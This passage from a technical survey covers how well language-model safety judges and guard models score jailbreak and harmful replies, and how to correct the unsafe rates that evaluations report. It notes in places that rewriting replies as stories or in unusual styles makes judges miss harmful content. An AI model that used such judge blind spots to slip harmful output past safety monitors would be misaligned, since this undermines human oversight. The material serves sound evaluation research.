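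Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request for this reason. With the same 22% precision, five flagged replies give a 71% chance that at least one is harmful. That figure holds only if the errors are independent, and *Escaping Alignment* suggests that they often aren't. If the model never gives a harmful answer to a particular request, every flagged reply to it is a false positive, and collecting more only adds false evidence. Having a person read a few flagged replies for each request is slower but avoids this problem.

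The team also released two test sets. ReliableBench keeps only the 41 of the 100 requests that the judges scored most accurately, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. Dropping the other 59 requests also changes what the benchmark measures. If subtle propaganda is hard to judge and explicit violence is easy, a test set of easy requests provides little information about propaganda.

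JudgeStressTest contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. Developers could use it to check whether a new judge avoids the same mistakes. A judge's score on it doesn't estimate ordinary accuracy, since the set consists of known failures.

### Stronger judges

Two later evaluations used more elaborate judges and checked them against human judgments. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for the research organisation FAR.AI, using three evaluators to decide whether an attack had worked. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used a set of language models that work in stages. The models first look for a refusal and decode any disguised text, then score separately whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help.

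| Judge | Human-labelled replies | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, tested by Gao | 596 | 2.6% | 16% |
| Three evaluators, Timm and colleagues | 600 | 23.6% | 2.3% |
| Staged judge, Maple and colleagues | 859 | 16.4% | 37.9% |

The three sets of replies differ, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. It does show that more elaborate designs still make many errors, and that judges differ in whether they lean toward false alarms or missed harm. The FAR.AI evaluators rarely raised false alarms but missed nearly a quarter of the harmful replies. Their 89.0% overall agreement with people implies that about 96% of the replies the evaluators flagged were harmful, compared with 22% for the StrongREJECT judge in the audit.

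FAR.AI also protected its main result against selection effects. Its researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques, so a few false positives were almost inevitable. But they counted a combination as a universal jailbreak only if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as chemistry. Scattered false positives at a rate of 2.3% would almost never reach that threshold.

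The MLCommons figures are another example of error rates that don't carry over to different text. The judge flagged 37.9% of safe replies in the labelled set. At that rate, the benchmark would have reported at least 37.9% of replies under attack as unsafe, but it reported 18.65%. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled set, which probably contained more borderline replies. The staged design didn't solve every problem with unfamiliar text either. The team had to leave one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the judge.

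A frontier model might do better on the replies in the "Coin Flip" audit, but that is an open question. Schwinn and colleagues tested open judges built for safety work. Gao tried three small general models as prompted judges and found sensitivities of 6%, 17% and 65% on the HarmBench replies, with precision between 81% and 94%. Gao left closed frontier models to future work and didn't tune the prompt, so another wording might have caught more harmful replies.

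### Training a judge to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos tried to remove the guard model's sensitivity to style by training it further without new human labels. They generated paraphrases of each text, had the model score them all, and chose one target score for the whole group. They then trained the model to bring every score in the group closer to that target.

Using the average as the target made the models more consistent, but it did so by pushing scores towards "safe", and a judge that calls everything safe never changes its verdict. Accuracy also fell slightly. The researchers therefore made the target depend on how the scores were spread. If a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, they set the target near the less safe scores. If a few looked much less safe, they set it near the safer scores. In balanced groups, they set it slightly on the unsafe side of the middle.

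The table gives the results before and after training. A flip means at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. The first pair of columns averages the flip rates for texts the model had rated confidently unsafe, uncertain and confidently safe, weighting each group equally. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels. The last pair covers confidently safe texts rewritten in styles that the training did not include, such as legal language and pirate talk.

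| Guard model | Flips, before | Flips, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Safe texts flipped in new styles, before | Safe texts flipped in new styles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
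| Granite Guardian (2B) | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

Flips fell by 45% to 81%, calibration error fell by up to 40%, and accuracy rose for five of the six models. In the unfamiliar styles, all six models became less likely to change a confident "unsafe" verdict to "safe". Llama Guard 3 (8B), for example, did so for 37% of these texts, down from 58%.

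After the training, both sizes of Llama Guard and the larger Granite Guardian were more likely than before to flag a safe text that had been rewritten in a new style. An operator who adopts the method should therefore measure false alarms on unusual but harmless writing. A more consistent judge can also still be inaccurate. The larger ShieldGemma changed its verdict about half as often after training but was still right on only 49% of the BeaverTails replies.

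The experiment covers natural variation in language, and the researchers didn't test the trained models against attacks. In the GuardChain study, Gemma's results showed that training on attacks can help a great deal when new attacks resemble the old ones, but Gemma did much worse on attacks from unfamiliar sources. A judge retrained on its known failures may likewise handle those well but miss unfamiliar attacks, so the developer needs to test it on attacks from sources not used in training, and on enough safe text to show whether false alarms have increased.

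## How judge errors change the safety rates that evaluations report

The unsafe rate that an evaluation reports is usually the share of replies that its judge flagged. Evaluators can estimate the true rate from this observed rate if they know how often the judge flags safe replies and misses unsafe ones among the replies being evaluated.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

A judge flags some of the unsafe replies, in proportion to its sensitivity, and some of the safe ones, in proportion to its false positive rate, which is 1 − specificity:

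observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It is now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for evaluations that use a language model as the judge. In the worked example for Llama Guard 3, the observed rate was 20.4%, the sensitivity 96% and the specificity 88%. The formula gives 0.084 / 0.84, or 10%, which is the true rate in that example.

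Lee and colleagues also work out whether the observed rate will be too high or too low. False alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate equals:

false positive rate / (false positive rate + false negative rate)

A judge's false flags and misses cancel out when the true failure rate equals the judge's false-flag rate divided by the sum of its false-flag and miss rates. The observed rate is too high for systems that fail less often than this and too low for those that fail more often. For Llama Guard 3 the balance point is 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%, so the judge would overstate the failure rate of almost any system. For the FAR.AI evaluators, which missed 23.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe ones, it is about 9%. Their observed rate would be 3.8% for a model that fails 2% of the time and 39% for one that fails 50% of the time, which makes the two models look more alike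 than they are.

### When errors differ between systems

Suppose a judge flags 12% of system A's replies and 10% of system B's. Its specificity is the same for both, but it catches a larger share of A's unsafe replies.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed unsafe rate | 12% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correction | 0.07 / 0.75 | 0.05 / 0.51 |
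| True unsafe rate | 9.3% | 9.8% |

B looks safer in the raw figures but is slightly less safe. A difference of 0.24 in sensitivity is realistic, since the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity fell by that much when Eiras and colleagues had replies rewritten as stories.

If the judge made the same errors on both systems, the order could not change. False alarms would add the same constant to both observed rates, and subtracting one rate from the other would remove it:

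observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call the expression in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags safe and unsafe replies at the same rate. If the judge has the same error rates on both sets of replies being compared, a J of 0.75 makes a true gap of 4 points appear as 3. Error rates that differ between the sets can reverse the measured gap.

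Unequal errors can also make a single system appear to improve. If A started writing in a style that lowered the judge's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.56, its observed failure rate would fall from 12% to 9.8% even though it failed just as often.

When harm is rare, differences in judge specificity affect observed failure rates much more than differences in sensitivity do. If two systems both fail 5% of the time, a 3-point difference in specificity separates their observed rates by 2.85 points, while the same difference in sensitivity separates them by only 0.15 points.

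Reversed rankings also occur in real data. Lee and colleagues tested judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. The raw verdicts sometimes ranked the models differently from the human votes, and in those cases the correction recovered more of the true order.

### Counting a success if any reply is flagged

False alarms add up when an attack tries a request many times and one flagged reply counts as success. If a judge has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe replies. On a benchmark of 200 requests, each tried 100 times, a model that never gave a harmful reply would appear to fail on about 127.

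An evaluator could put this 37% into the correction formula, but the result would depend heavily on the exact false positive rate. Suppose 70% of the requests appear broken, and the judge never overlooks a request that the attack really has broken:

| False positive rate per reply | Safe requests that appear broken | Corrected share of broken requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 60% | 26% |
| 1.0% | 63% | 18% |
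| 1.1% | 67% | 9% |

Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 points would take human labels on about 38,000 safe replies. Having people check every flagged reply would take much less work, because the judge would flag only about 200 of a completely safe model's 20,000 replies to this benchmark.

Verdicts on replies to the same request are often correlated, which makes the inflation smaller. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five wordings, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of the requests drew at least one reply that the judge labeled unsafe. If the outcomes had been independent, the range would have been 26% to 58%.

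Repeated attempts can also reveal real failures. In the same study, the judge gave 5% to 13% of the requests a safe verdict in the original wording and an unsafe one in another. The team repeated the original wording five times for two of the models, at their least random output setting, and found no new unsafe verdicts, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the extra failures. But this check wouldn't detect a judge that consistently misread one of the other wordings. If the judge's errors were independent and it wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, four extra wordings would add false failures on up to 4% of the requests. Zhou and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with a person's on 185 replies and found close agreement in English and Chinese, so judge errors probably account for only part of the increase.

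### What happens when the judge is replaced

Many studies never measure their judge's error rates. Running a second judge on the same replies shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge, though it doesn't show which judge is right.

The clinical study *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested a prompt that told four models to list the evidence they had and lacked, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient. Each model answered 300 medical questions with an ordinary prompt and again with the new one. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave a definite answer on insufficient evidence without expressing uncertainty or asking for what was missing.

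According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the new prompt reduced the unsafe rate from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 points before rounding. The drop was only 13.1 points when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same 1,200 pairs of replies.

Across all 3,534 replies that both judges scored, including some from a further experiment, they agreed on 67%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-nano flagged about 39% of the replies and Sonnet about 7%, which gives a chance agreement of 59.4% and this value of Cohen's kappa:

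κ = (0.671 − 0.594) / (1 − 0.594) = 0.19

The two judges had a low kappa of 0.19, and their disagreement was mostly in one direction. GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 replies, while Sonnet alone flagged 15. The judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by less than 5 for Grok 4.3, so replacing the judge would also change comparisons between the models.

Three physicians then rated samples of replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. In a sample chosen to contain more unsafe replies, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all 6 that most of the physicians called unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. In another sample, two physicians were able to assess 46 of the replies that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, and they agreed with Sonnet that none of them was unsafe. Afrasyab had excluded the third physician's ratings of that sample as unreliable.

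Applying a single correction based on these error rates to the main result gives an impossible value for one of the two prompts. The corrected rate is (0.493 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 8%, for the ordinary prompt, but −37% for the new prompt. Either GPT-5.4-nano raised fewer false alarms on replies to the new prompt, or its error rates in the physicians' sample don't apply to the main comparison. If it raised fewer false alarms, part of the 24.7-point drop reflects a change in the judge's errors rather than in the models' safety.

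Both judges found an improvement, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Afrasyab also ruled out that GPT-5.4-nano was just rewarding the new prompt's section headings. When another prompt used the same headings but told the models to commit to an answer, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 80% of the replies.

### Six judges and six criteria

How much judges disagree also depends on the question. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues gave six general language models the same replies and asked six yes-or-no questions about each. The replies responded to two groups of requests. The first had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The second had 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects.

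The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that uses the same scale but can handle more than two raters. A negative value means that they agree less often than chance would produce. The results for replies in English were:

| Question about the reply | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
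| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

Raw agreement can mislead. The judges agreed on helpfulness about 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence and crime. Alpha was lower for advice because the judges called almost all of it helpful, which made chance agreement high.

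A low alpha does not prove that a judge is bad, because a few disagreements can pull alpha or kappa close to zero when nearly every reply has the same label. In the advice group, the judges agreed on refusals 99.8% of the time, but alpha was only 0.40. Evaluators should therefore report raw agreement and each judge's flag rate alongside kappa or alpha.

The judges did disagree about whether the advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges rated most of them safe. An evaluation of financial advice could therefore report that most replies fail or that few do, depending on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results can't show which verdict was correct. The dispute seems to be about what the policy should be, and a written rule on regulated advice might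 resolve much of it.

### Estimating the judge's errors by hand

To measure a judge's errors, people have to label some of the replies it flagged and some it didn't, separately for each system because the errors may differ. They shouldn't see the judge's verdicts while labeling, and the evaluator should decide beforehand how to count any middle label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial".

Suppose a judge flags 1,200 of system A's 10,000 replies, and people label a random 150 from the flagged group and 150 from the rest:

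| | All replies | Labelled | Unsafe in the sample | Estimated unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 150 | 93 (62%) | 744 |
| Not flagged | 8,800 | 150 | 3 (2%) | 176 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 96 | 920 |

The estimated true rate is 920 of 10,000, or 9.2%, and the estimated sensitivity is 744 of 920, or 81%. Dividing 93 by 96 would wrongly give a sensitivity of 97%, because the sample includes 1 in 8 of the flagged replies but about 1 in 59 of the others.

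The 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 7% to 11%. It is approximate because the estimate of missed harm depends on three replies. Labelling 300 replies chosen at random from all 10,000 would give a wider interval, about 6% to 12.5%.

An evaluator may also have a separate set of labelled replies and use it to estimate the sensitivity and specificity for the correction formula. The interval must then include the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues give the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, as:

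SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the observed rate among n judged replies, θ is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled safe and unsafe replies. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The paper also makes small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels.

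Suppose 1,000 judged replies from system A produced the observed rate of 12%, and people labelled 200 safe and 100 unsafe replies to measure the judge's errors. The corrected rate is 9.3%, with an interval of about 5% to 14%. For system B, with the same amount of data, the interval is about 3% to 17%. The corrected rates favour A, but the data can't establish which system is safer. Ignoring the judge's errors would have given A an interval of 10% to 14%, which excludes its true rate.

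Judging more replies would narrow system A's interval only slightly, from 4.6 points on each side with 1,000 replies to 3.8 points with an unlimited number. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so the evaluator would gain more by labelling more safe replies. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first, then dividing the remaining work according to the error rates found. For system A, their rule gives about 3.7 safe replies for every unsafe one.

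In simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled replies, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

An evaluator with a fixed number of labels might still do better to ignore the judge and calculate the unsafe rate from the labels alone. The table uses the condition that Lee and colleagues derive for large label sets. It assumes that the judge can score unlimited replies and has equal sensitivity and specificity.

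| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the corrected judge is more precise than labels alone |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

This is a serious limit for safety evaluations, where true rates are often low. If a model fails on 2% of ordinary requests, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 98% before this correction beats simply using the labels. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although a judge met the condition on an easier benchmark.

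### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the human labels with the judge's verdicts. People label a random sample of the replies, and the evaluator uses the judge's net error on that sample to adjust its rate on all the replies:

estimate = judge's rate on all replies + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 replies as unsafe. In a random sample of 300 of those 10,000 replies, people call 10% unsafe and the judge flags 13%. The corrected estimate of the unsafe rate for all 10,000 is 12% + (10% − 13%), or 9%.

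A refined version, PPI++, chooses how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the sample)

If λ is 1, this is the original method, and if λ is 0, it ignores the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the value that makes the estimate most precise:

λ ≈ θ(1 − θ) × J / [p(1 − p)]

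For system A, λ is about 0.6, and the estimate becomes 10% + 0.6 × (12% − 13%), or 9.4%. The 300 labels then give about the same precision as 550 labels would without the judge. For system B, where the judge is weaker, they give the precision of about 400. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. A weak judge therefore saves little labelling but does little harm to the estimate. Fiedler reports that PPI++ was also more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen formula in simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), especially with poor judges.

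Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled replies to be a random sample of the replies in the evaluation. If an evaluator reuses an old set with a different share of unsafe replies, the estimate will be biased. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works in that case, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared the formula with its own method, which learns to predict the human label from the judge's score. When the share of positive labels differed between the labelled set and the test, the formula was off by less than 0.7 points on average, while the paper's method was off by as much as 14.

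### When the correction becomes unstable

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. If the observed rate is off by 1 point, the corrected rate is off by 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. The judges in the "Coin Flip" audit averaged a J of only about 0.1 on the replies tested there. When J is zero, the observed rate is the same whatever the true rate is, so no correction is possible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore states that the formula assumes the judge flags unsafe replies more often than safe ones. PolyGuard did not meet this condition on the disguised Chinese queries.

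The formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is below the estimated false positive rate. This can happen by chance when a system is very safe. If the judge flags 4% of replies and its false positive rate is 5%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, and evaluators usually report zero with an interval above it. A large negative rate suggests that the error rates were estimated from unsuitable replies. For example, with the error rates from the staged judge's labelled set, the formula would change the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark's reported 18.65% to −42%.

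Using one set of error rates for two systems is also risky. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 (12B) with Qwen 2.5 (7B) on exam questions, using a judge to decide whether each answer was correct. The answer key gave the true difference in accuracy. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, with a positive number meaning that Gemma did better:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
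|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting both models with shared error rates more than doubled the error. Correcting each model with its own error rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ identified the better model, though it overestimated the difference.

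An evaluator could have anticipated the problem in biology by measuring J for each model, but the mathematics results show that this check isn't enough. The two values of J there were 0.40 and 0.52, close enough for the difference to be due to chance, yet the shared correction made one model look clearly better when the two were almost equally good. When two systems have similar rates, a small difference in the judge's errors can determine which one appears better.

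Fiedler recommends that evaluators state whether their figures are raw or corrected, which method they used, and whether the systems shared a labelled set. They should also report the size of that set, the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and the difference in J between systems. If J is low or differs widely between systems, evaluators should weaken their claims instead of searching for the method that gives the most favourable result.

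### How AILuminate allows for its evaluator's errors

AILuminate, a public safety benchmark from MLCommons, grades systems on a five-step scale by their share of safe replies. The benchmark's evaluator combines fine-tuned guard models with prompted judges, and people check selected replies to calibrate it (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). MLCommons set the thresholds to minimise how many unsafe replies the evaluator calls safe.

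That choice makes false alarms more common. *AILuminate* (2025), the report on version 1.0, acknowledges that a safe reply is much more likely to be judged unsafe than an unsafe reply is to be judged safe. It gives each result an error band, which widens as a system's results get worse and can cover more than one grade. Two systems with different grades may therefore be equally safe. The report describes the band as wider than expected, and its planned improvements include lower evaluator uncertainty, clearer guidelines for labellers and more human labels per reply.

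The jailbreak version of the benchmark subtracts a system's share of safe replies under attack from its share on ordinary prompts. Goel and colleagues use the same evaluator for both so that the two figures are comparable, but that evaluator can have different error rates on the two sets of replies. Suppose a system's true unsafe rate rises from 10% to 30% under attack, while the evaluator's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.56 and its specificity stays at 0.95. The observed unsafe rate rises from 12.5% to 20.3%, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as less than 8. To detect this, people would have to label replies from both conditions.

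### When people disagree

Every correction treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the labels or that the evaluator has a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements, and they leave other cases to future work.

Raters often disagree substantially in safety work. For *CAREBench*, a benchmark of risks to children, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) had 30 parents rate replies as acceptable or unacceptable. When a second parent rated the replies to 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time (kappa = 0.525). The benchmark uses such ratings to calibrate its panel of three language models.

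Suppose each reply has a correct label and each parent independently mislabels safe and unsafe replies at the same rate. Agreement of 78% then implies that each parent is wrong about 13% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore appear to be wrong on about 13% of replies when scored against one parent's labels. If the true unsafe rate were 10%, one parent's labels would put it at about 20%, and a correction based on those labels would also give about 20% on average. Using more replies would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 20%.

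Having several people label each reply reduces this kind of error if their mistakes are mostly independent, but it doesn't resolve real disagreements about what is acceptable. In the physicians' sample, which was enriched with unsafe replies, a majority judged 6 of the 66 usable replies unsafe (9.1%), and at least one physician judged 8 unsafe (12.1%). The difference between these rates is larger than the difference between systems A and B. An evaluator can report results under both rules to show whether a ranking depends on how disagreements between labelers are handled.
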